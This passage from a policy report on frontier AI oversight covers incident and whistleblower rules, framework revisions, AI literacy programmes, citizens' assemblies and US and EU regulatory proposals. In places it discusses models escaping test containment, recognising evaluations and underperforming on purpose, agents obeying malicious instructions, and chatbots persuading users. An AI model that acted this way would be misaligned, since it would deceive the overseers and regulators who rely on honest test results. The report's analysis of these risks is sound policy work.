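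The EU Code is clearer about cyberattacks. Signatories must report a serious one within five days of learning that their model was involved. The Code does not specify the exact criteria for a serious incident, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*. OpenAI may have reported the breach to California, the AI Office or both, but because such reports are confidential, these laws give the public no way to find out.

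The incident rules in the three laws don't require a developer to tell the victim, though that would have been the most useful disclosure in July. New York's original bill would probably have required a report to the state. According to Hunton, it covered cases where a frontier model acted on its own without a user asking it to, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm.

The disclosure had political effects. By 24 August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

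### Whistleblowers

Employees may see warning signs long before anyone else, but they can be fired for speaking up. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements that put their shares at risk if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms.

SB 53 bans contracts and retaliation that stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and share reports with directors every quarter. A director accused in a report doesn't receive it.

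If an employee sues and shows that reporting probably contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. That protection is strong but covers few people, because the employee must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. The new protections also don't cover going to the press.

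The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so New York employees depend on the state's general labour law. The EU's Code lists a ban on retaliation as one example of a healthy company culture. When the Code came out in July 2025, the chairs of its safety chapter said existing legal protections were too limited and asked the AI Office for a dedicated reporting channel. The Commission opened one that November.

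### What developers have disclosed

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A developer that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors.

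Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken a promise. The scores measure written frameworks, and companies may do more or less than they promised in them. The scoring also involved judgement, and some low marks may reflect how new the field is.

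Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) followed 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers and compared the actual changes with each company's own account of them. The eight revisions that came with such an account contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 30% of those changes entirely, and for another 34% they mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction.

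Google DeepMind, for example, once defined a danger threshold partly by AI doubling the pace of research compared with 2020–2024. The company removed the figure and the dates in a later version, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies did not fully announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. If the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes, weakenings make up just under half of the total.

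AI models did much of the coding, and no other person checked it independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or partly, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the combined 64%.

SB 53 requires large developers to justify any "material modification" to their frameworks, but doesn't define the term. xAI published no account of its June 2026 revision, in which Zhu found 44 material changes. Zhu proposes that the law require a list of every such change and its direction. This would take very little work, since the company already knows what it changed. A version with the edits marked would also work. Anthropic already publishes these for most of its revisions, though not for its largest.

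The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 questions about topics including training data, computing power and effects on users. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, so the fall doesn't reflect only a change in developers' behaviour. The index scores openness rather than safety, so a company could score well by honestly describing a dangerous product.

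### Whether disclosure improves conduct

Good evidence from other fields shows that transparency requirements can change companies' behavior. In the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to start giving customers an annual report on water quality. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead found that larger suppliers in Massachusetts, which had to mail the report, cut their violations by 30–44% as a result. Customers could understand a violation because the law set limits for contaminants.

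Disclosure can also encourage the wrong behaviour. After New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, David Dranove and colleagues found that surgeons and hospitals shifted towards healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse. An AI developer might similarly choose easier tests, or stop testing once it had a reassuring result.

There isn't yet comparable evidence for AI laws. Zhu found that companies failed to fully announce 60% of the changes in three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% in five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are far too few to show the law's effect, but they give no sign of improvement. The July incident supports a more modest claim, that disclosure lets other people respond, since Congress could not have discussed containment rules in response to the breach if OpenAI had kept it secret.

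Selective reporting is the most serious practical problem. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It also requires only summaries of assessments that the company designed. The EU Code handles this better by requiring developers to give the AI Office all the test results relevant to a model's risks, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection stops a company from submitting only its best examples, though it could still choose a weak test.

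Security is a good reason to keep some details from the public, such as instructions for defeating a model's protections, but a weaker reason to keep them from a regulator. Both states restrict access to reports on internal use because the regulator's files could attract spies. However, a short incident report would be much less valuable to a thief than the model itself.

Complaints about paperwork carry more weight if the rules cover many companies. The chairs of the EU safety chapter expected the rules to cover between 5 and 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. Raising the threshold would avoid burdening developers well behind the frontier. The state laws reduce duplication by accepting a system card in place of a separate report, and they let officials accept federal incident reporting that is at least as strict. For a company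 with more than $500 million in revenue, the remaining cost seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle.

Most readers can't check even a complete system card, but they don't need to if a few capable people can do it for them, as financial analysts do with company accounts. This is a good argument for giving evaluators access to models and for hiring more regulators. Without such staff, the extra pages in a longer model report would mostly go unread. The EU chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

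### Near misses and the aviation model

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain and killed all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood similar approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report dangerous situations to NASA, which isn't their regulator. NASA removes details that could identify people and warns the industry about hazards. A person who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

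Near misses often have the same causes as accidents and are more common, so they give investigators more cases to learn from before anyone dies. People may also describe them more honestly because there is no death to blame on anyone. Near-miss reports can't show how common a problem is, because not everyone reports, but one good report can be enough to reveal a hazard.

The EU Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A signatory doesn't have to report every near miss, but it must update its model report if one seriously undermines its argument that the model's risks are acceptable. The AI Office then sees the update. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't mention near misses, although their category for deceptive models can apply before any harm occurs.

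A reporting system for AI could require companies to file a confidential report whenever a model gets past one layer of containment, even if another layer stops it. Companies would be more willing to comply if an independent body received the reports and shared the lessons without naming the companies involved. As in NIH's draft policy for laboratories, regulators could agree not to penalise honest reports, while keeping their power to punish a company that hid an incident.

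An incident-reporting system should collect events like the warning signs that OpenAI missed before July. Other developers running similar tests could have used a report to check their own test environments. A pilot usually knows at once that the plane nearly hit a mountain, but OpenAI had to recognise what its models were doing before it could report it. A duty to report would therefore need to come with a duty to monitor tests closely enough to notice when a model gets out of the test environment.

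## Public education and participation

Proposals for AI oversight often include public education, partly because disclosure by AI developers is useful only if someone outside the companies understands it. Public education can have at least four aims, which need different programmes.

| Aim | Who needs to learn | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Safer use | Anyone who uses AI | Practice in checking answers and recognising manipulation |
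| Informed consent to policy | Voters | Time with the evidence and with people who disagree |
| Pressure on developers | Customers, journalists and investors | Comparable facts about each company's conduct |
| More people able to take part in oversight | Future evaluators and officials | Technical training, computing power and jobs |

Most existing education programmes aim to help people use AI more safely. A course on checking a chatbot's answers does not train people to work for a regulator, and a country could train excellent AI evaluators while its voters remained badly informed.

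### School frameworks and Article 4

UNESCO launched separate AI competency frameworks for students and teachers in 2024, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *UNESCO AI competency Framework for Students and Teachers*. INEE's *AI competency framework for students* describes 12 competencies in four areas: a human-centred mindset, ethics, techniques and applications, and system design. Students progress from understanding to applying to creating. *AI Competency Framework for Teachers* (Miao and Çukurova, 2024) sets out 15 competencies, including how to use AI in lessons.

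These frameworks are voluntary for governments, as is a newer one for primary and secondary schools that the OECD and the European Commission launched in June 2026. More than 2,000 people commented on its draft, according to the two organizations' *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026).

The EU has gone further and made AI literacy a legal duty for companies. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required those that supply or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. Lawmakers compromised, and Digital Policy Alert dates the change to 27 July 2026. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that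 each person reaches a certain level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026).

The change is reasonable because no employer could have guaranteed what every employee understood, but it also makes the duty easier to satisfy with an hour-long slide presentation. With or without the change, Article 4 covers employees and others who act for the company, not the general public.

### Estonia's AI Leap

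Estonia's AI Leap, one of the most ambitious national programmes, began in 2025 and covers all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers in the pilot year. Between 64% and 90% of Estonian students were already using tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork, and the organisers decided a ban wouldn't be credible. The education ministry and private partners split the €4 million budget equally, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*.

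Teachers received training and premium ChatGPT and Gemini accounts from August 2025. Students had to wait until late January 2026 because schools had no legal basis for using AI in lessons until the law changed in December. OpenAI and University of Tartu researchers built the students' app, which runs on ChatGPT but behaves more like a tutor. If a student requests an essay on the Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for. The organisers test the app against 19 criteria from educational psychologists, such as whether it gets students to explain their reasoning.

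By March 2026, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week. About 900 students had tried it before the national release, and their reaction was encouraging. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's own report on its work with education ministries, gives a less favorable later rating, an average of 3.07 out of 5 from 182 respondents. This doesn't show that the app is bad for learning, since students may well dislike software that won't write their essays.

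The University of Tartu is running a large randomised trial with Stanford and OpenAI to measure the effect on learning. OpenAI's November report did not yet include any results on learning. By then the programme was already expanding across general and vocational education, according to Eurydice, the EU's education information network.

### Training for developing countries

In July 2026 Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). He also promised AI application centres with the African Union, ASEAN and other regional groups, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries.

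China's promise amounts to 1,000 training places a year. If it divided them equally among the 134 countries in the developing world's negotiating bloc at the UN, each would get seven or eight. A few trained officials could make a difference to a government as small as Barbados's, but hardly any to Indonesia's. The content also matters, because a course on running the weather system would be useful but wouldn't teach anyone to test a frontier model.

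The call to action from the Barbados summit in November urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity, and participants proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, according to Xinhua. Chips and training need to arrive at the same time, because newly trained evaluators without chips to work with will probably look for jobs abroad.

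### Whether teaching changes knowledge, trust or behaviour

School lessons about AI appear to raise measured AI literacy by a large amount. *The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026) combined 57 results from 16 articles and found an average gain of 0.89 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.24.

Many researchers measure AI literacy by asking people to rate themselves. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) pooled three comparisons of what people believed they knew about AI with what they could demonstrate, and found a correlation of 0.055, which is close to zero. A programme that reports only higher self-ratings may therefore have raised participants' confidence without much improving their knowledge.

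Studies of behaviour are more informative. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Two days later, students solved science problems with a chatbot; 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Half of the suggested prompts left out important information. Workshop students accepted 52% of these incomplete prompts, compared with 67% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group (an effect of 0.80 standard deviations). The workshop students' final answers were modestly better.

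The school assigned whole classes to groups by timetable, and 27 students who attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Students' self-ratings didn't reliably predict how they behaved.

A shorter lesson did less well in a randomised study of 36 Estonian students in their final year of school. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave half of them a text about how ChatGPT works and fails that took about four minutes to read. All the students then worked on maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT that was wrong half the time. Those who read the text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, against 56% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 37% of the correct answers, against 19% (0.78 standard deviations). The text seems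 to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT without making them better at judging its advice, although a study this small could have missed an improvement.

Teaching seems to work better against persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 274 American adults to watch a video on the history of AI or to complete a tutorial in which they played the part of a language model being trained. A chatbot then tried to persuade them to donate to charity, hand over money for no good reason, or book a particular hotel. The tutorial cut the odds of persuasion by 42%, though the confidence interval ran from 4% to 65%. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in both groups.

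In the largest of these experiments, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for a political position, usually one opposed to their own. Some first read a few sentences warning that people can instruct AI to persuade and that it may present evidence selectively. Without the warning, opinions moved by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced this movement by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%) and had no significant effect on general trust in AI.

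Participants read the warning just before the conversation, so the result doesn't show that a lesson at school would protect them years later. It supports requiring chatbots to display warnings at least as much as it supports school lessons. Honest companies could comply cheaply, but anyone running a covert propaganda campaign would leave the warning out, and people would then have to remember it themselves.

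Large surveys can't show whether lessons on using AI help. Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn* (2026) reported that in PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, students who had chatbots write their essays scored lower, unless their lessons had taught them to check the output. But weaker students may rely on chatbots more, and better schools may be more likely to teach checking. Randomised trials in England in 2027 should provide better evidence. Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* describes one that will examine how well pupils judge when to leave a task to AI.

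### The Cambridge review board

A government can also seek informed consent through participation, by giving a few ordinary people enough time and information to advise on a particular decision rather than teaching everyone a little.

In 1976, a year after the Asilomar conference, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA work at P3, the second-highest of four containment levels. The city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and created an Experimentation Review Board. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that the board had nine members, none of them research scientists, though several worked in public health. The Harvard Crimson counted eight members.

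In January 1977 the board recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH Guidelines, with extra precautions. The most important was to use a weakened strain of bacteria in every P3 experiment. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought this precaution strict enough for P4. The board's chairman, former mayor Daniel Hayes, replied that it added "one more caution on the experiment, at not much trouble to the researcher" (Dalton, *DNA, Eventually*, the Crimson). Meselson and George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's work.

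The city then passed regulations that went beyond the federal rules. They required safety training for laboratory workers and put technicians on the committees that reviewed experiments, according to the National Library of Medicine. Technicians had good reason to ask about precautions because they would have been among the first to catch an infection.

The board had several advantages that a panel on AI might lack. It had a specific question and months to study it, and universities had a reason to cooperate while their experiments were on hold. It also reported to a council that could regulate the laboratories. Harvard couldn't easily have moved its biologists to another city, whereas an AI company can train a model wherever it finds chips and electricity.

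### A Swiss citizens' assembly

In November 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, a federal university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly on AI with the University of Geneva. According to the final report, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people in French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing and available to attend for four days. The organisers then used a weighted lottery to choose 40 people to reflect the population's mix of ages, sexes, education and political views.

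The lottery corrected some imbalances among the volunteers. About 49% of them had a university-level education, compared with 38% of the final group. But only about 2.5% of the people invited had volunteered, and weighting cannot make volunteers representative of people who had no interest in spending two weekends discussing AI.

On the first weekend, members heard from experts and two members of parliament, then chose the issues that mattered most to them. On the second, they narrowed eight groups of issues to five and drafted proposals, voting where necessary. The report lists 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, steady research funding, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a levy on companies whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and awareness courses for all ages.

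The report records no promise from any authority to act on the proposals or answer them. Cambridge's council had asked its board for advice on a decision the council was about to make, while the Swiss organisers planned mainly to publicise the results and look for ways to bring them into future debates. To have influence, an assembly needs a government to agree beforehand to respond publicly to each proposal by a fixed date.

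Ireland may be a better place to try a citizens' assembly on AI. A parliamentary committee there has recommended one, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*. An earlier assembly set up by parliament led to the 2018 referendum that ended the country's near-total ban on abortion. In Britain, a report in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent assembly.

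A government should decide which questions to give a citizens' assembly before convening it, a problem Xiyue (2026) raises in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*. An assembly seems well suited to deciding how much risk the public should accept in return for a useful product, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a developer's test environment can contain a model.

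### Responsibility, shelf life and sponsors

Critics worry that education shifts responsibility from developers to users. This concern is valid because education helps only with harms that depend on the user's own choices. A patient who has learned to write better prompts still can't stop somebody else's AI agent from attacking her hospital. Education can also fall short when users could protect themselves. The Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's limits still accepted about half of its wrong answers. Developers therefore shouldn't get credit for a safety measure if they only publish advice. But a country can have both education and regulation, and the Swiss assembly asked for both awareness courses and an audit body.

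Teaching material also goes out of date quickly. An organiser of AI Leap told e-Estonia's *AI Leap 2025* that "even three years is a long time" in technology and saw no reason to plan further ahead. Puppart and Aru used puzzles that ChatGPT got wrong in 2024, and a lesson built around those mistakes could now teach students to distrust correct answers. Habits such as checking whether an answer fits the question, or asking who set up the chatbot and why, should stay useful for longer. Students at the workshop in France practised such habits on subjects unrelated to the later test, but nobody has checked whether they kept them months later.

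The objection about who pays is harder to answer. OpenAI and the University of Tartu both helped build Estonia's app. OpenAI is also a partner in the app's trial, which the university is running, and the university's Centre for Ethics produced what AI Leap calls an independent risk analysis. Random assignment limits how much anyone can bias the trial's result, but the partners can still influence which outcomes they measure and how they present them. In its own report, OpenAI advises governments to commission evaluations that suppliers can't veto, and accepts that the number of accounts and satisfaction scores aren't evidence of learning. Estonia could follow that advice by paying a university with no role in the app to repeat the analysis.

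The Swiss assembly had a milder version of the same problem. EPFL's AI Center co-funded it, one of the center's professors gave the main introduction to AI, and the members then recommended steady research funding for institutions including EPFL. The members also came to view AI more favourably. They may simply have learned more, and they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But people have difficulty judging what a presentation left out, so a future organiser should let critics of AI choose some of the speakers.

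## National regulators

Only a government can order a developer to hold back a model. The European Union has given its AI Office that power. The United States has no federal regulator for frontier AI. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models but can't require developers to submit them or to act on the results.

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it CAISI in 2025. CAISI needs no permission to test open-weight models. In September 2025, for example, it reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. No statute established CAISI, so a future commerce secretary could close it. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced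 by House Science* (2026).

### The American proposals

Within ten days in June 2026, the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for overseeing frontier models. President Trump's executive order relies on voluntary reviews. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* would require an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release. Anthropic's framework would also give a government agency some power over dangerous models.

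In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a model in an emergency. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed controls on training as well as release.

| Proposal | Developers covered | Who tests | What could stop a model |
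|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Those that volunteer | The federal government | Nothing in the voluntary review |
| OpenAI blueprint | Frontier developers | CAISI, plus private assessors | Nothing before release |
| Anthropic framework | Above 10^25 FLOP, with high revenue or spending | The developer and an independent evaluator | A government agency, possibly through a court |
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for richer companies | The developer, and a licensed evaluator for the largest | The commerce secretary, if the risk is imminent |
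| Amodei's November plan | Frontier labs | Outside testers, and evaluators stationed in the labs | The government, which could block risky training |

Amodei had been more cautious about early legislation. In his June essay, he recalled that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a law written then could easily have created pointless work. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that by June 2026 he thought the evidence had changed enough to justify compulsory testing for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

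### Which developers to cover

A compute threshold alone could cover a university that trained one large model on borrowed chips, so some proposals add a financial test. Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that use more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and adds duties based on a company's finances over the previous three years.

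| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any amount | Publish a report on each new model and report incidents, usually within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Follow a published safety framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Have a licensed evaluator judge whether the safety measures are adequate |

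Because the bill joins its criteria for the second tier with "and", a laboratory that spent $20 billion without selling anything would never reach that tier, however capable its models were. It would still have to report incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an evaluator. Anthropic's proposal would include such a laboratory because it joins the criteria with "or".

The bill also lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. They may need to lower it as algorithms improve, and Anthropic's framework suggests adding a threshold based on what models can do.

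### Who tests, and who chooses the tester

Developers know their models best, but they also have the most to lose from an unfavorable evaluation. A government team has no sales to protect, but it has to compete for staff with developers that can pay far more. Most of the proposals therefore include private evaluators.

A company that can choose its evaluator may look for a lenient one, which Anthropic's framework calls "evaluator shopping". Even without bribery, an evaluator that is satisfied with a few days will get more work than one that asks for six weeks and unrestricted access, which gives other evaluators a reason to ask for less. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could ask several agencies for a preliminary view of a mortgage security and pay for the most favourable rating.

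Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least when the stakes are high. Developers could pay into a common fund, as the polluting plants in Gujarat effectively did in Duflo's experiment. Evaluators would disclose their investments, publish their reviews and say whether they disagreed with the developer's main claims. They might also have to wait before taking a job with a company they had reviewed.

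The FRONTIER Act relies more on licensing. The evaluator would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress it or ask for a softer draft. An evaluator would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix. These are good incentives, but the developer would still choose the evaluator. The bill would also protect licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. That may persuade more firms to enter a risky business, though it would remove one of their reasons to be careful.

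Randomly assigning evaluators to companies seems the best way to prevent lenient evaluations, because evaluators could no longer win business by being lenient. Such a rule may be hard to pass, since companies and the evaluators they favour would lose by it. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board to assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law required a study first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never created the board.

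The government could also do the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier labs, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry. Anthropic accepts that a public body could eventually replace private evaluators.

### What counts as failure

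A regulator with the power to stop a model needs a definition of what counts as failure. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's blueprint uses the term "severe risk" in its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability without defining it.

Anthropic lists four violations. Three are procedural: missing reports, an evaluator who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, and an evaluation without enough time or access. The fourth occurs when the developer or the evaluator finds that a model still poses a significant risk of catastrophe with its protections in place. The procedural violations would be much easier to prove, and they would let an agency act against a company that had avoided proper testing.

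Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's protections are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard could permit a lot of risk. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $100 million a year. The model would pass easily if it were worth $5 billion a year to its users, even though the people harmed might never have used it. If two competent evaluators put the probability at 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100, the bill gives the government no obvious way to decide between them.

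### One model under each scheme

In a hypothetical case, each scheme is already in force and a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue plans to release a model on 1 March. The developer's tests suggest that the model's protections prevent it from helping with biological weapons, but a skilled outside team could defeat those protections in two weeks and get detailed help.

Under the executive order, a developer can decline a government review and release its model. If it agrees to a review and government testers find a flaw, they can tell the developer, but the review gives officials no power to delay the release. Most developers would probably fix the flaw to avoid being blamed for ignoring a warning if an attack followed.

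OpenAI's blueprint would require the developer to give CAISI the model. If CAISI has a team free, it finds the flaw and warns the company. If its staff are busy with a competitor's model, the deadline passes and the developer can release this one without an evaluation result. CAISI can't block the release even if it completes the evaluation. The model would be on sale on 1 March, though the government could withhold contracts under the blueprint's "procurement gate" and victims could sue later.

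Anthropic's framework is stricter, though it might not stop this release either. The developer would have to publish a system card with the new model and regularly hire an evaluator, but it could release each model without waiting for the evaluator's opinion. If the evaluator reported in May that the model posed a significant risk, the agency could seek fines, stop the company from releasing more models until it corrected the problem, and in an extreme case restrict access to this one. The agency could act before 1 March only if it had already found a violation, for example because the evaluator had examined the model while staff were using it.

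Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the regulator's power as authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments. "Deter" is more accurate for the first dangerous model, because the framework doesn't require independent evaluation before release. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the framework to aviation regulation, but the FAA certifies a new type of airliner before it carries passengers. Lawmakers could match this by requiring the evaluation before release, which would matter most for open-weight models, because a regulator can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

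Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed evaluator who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development or internal use as well as its release. It would be hard to show that the risk was imminent if nobody had yet tried to misuse the model.

A regulator that acted only at release would have been too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei's November plan would put evaluators inside the labs, where they might find flaws before a lab set a release date. It would also require labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

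### What tests can't establish

No test can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, though longer testing makes it less likely that testers have missed one. More testing helps much less if the model can recognise a test, because it could then behave better than usual or hide an ability by performing badly on purpose. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

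A model that recognises tests can greatly distort a regulator's estimate of how often it misbehaves. If a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases, 300 realistic tests will almost certainly reveal it. But if the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, it will misbehave in only 0.5% of all tests, and there is a 22% chance (0.995^300) that 300 tests will show no failures. The regulator would then conclude, with apparent 95% confidence, that the rate was below 1%.

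Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for example by replaying real tasks, and they can look for signs in a model's reasoning or internal activity that it recognises the test. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and tools for reading internal activity are not yet reliable enough to show whether it has.

A regulator can also ask whether the developer's monitoring would work against a model that was trying to cause harm. Testers make a model misbehave and measure how often the monitors catch it. This test doesn't depend on the model behaving naturally, but it assumes that the testers' attacks are as good as the model's own would be. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. Officials should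 treat a good test result as one piece of the evidence for a model's safety.

### Duties that arrive before the methods

The Institute for Security and Technology's main criticism of OpenAI's blueprint is that the duties it lists have to be done in order, and nobody knows how to do some of them yet. CAISI can't evaluate a model for loss of control until researchers agree on how to measure it, and developers can't hire certified assessors until someone creates a certification system. Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop the missing methods later, with the companies it evaluates.

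Defining terms can take just as long. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness. It gives officials 180 days to write rules for licensing evaluators. Applicants would propose their own test methods, which allows competition between methods, but before granting a licence officials would have to find that every part of the applicant's plan was adequate to ensure acceptable protection from catastrophe. They could hardly say that honestly of today's tests, so they might license nobody or approve plans they didn't believe in.

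Companies can report stolen model weights, keep records of their tests and give evaluators access without any advance in the science of testing, so these duties need not be postponed. Compulsory access would also help researchers develop the missing methods. Requirements that treat a test score as proof of safety should wait, as should any rule that cancels existing laws before their replacement works.

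### The EU AI Office

The European Union already has most of the powers that Americans are debating. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office can then demand documents. It can also evaluate the model, or appoint outside experts to do so, through the developer's interface or the source code. If it finds a serious problem, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces fines based on its turnover.

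Developers don't need the AI Office's approval before a release, but the Office can act without showing that a catastrophe is imminent. Its fines increase with a company's size, an approach Anthropic recommends for the United States. The FRONTIER Act would instead set fixed amounts, including up to $10 million a day for violating an emergency order.

OpenAI reported its July break-in to the AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months. How well it uses them will depend on whether it can hire people who can challenge a developer's account of its own model. A developer can defend itself before the Commission decides and can ask the EU's courts to review a fine.

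### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The economist George Stigler made the classic version of this argument in 1971. He thought industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors, and that a few firms with a lot at stake will lobby harder than millions of consumers who each have little at stake.

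A safety team and an outside evaluator cost a frontier AI company roughly the same whether it has a billion customers or a thousand, so compliance costs a smaller company proportionally more.

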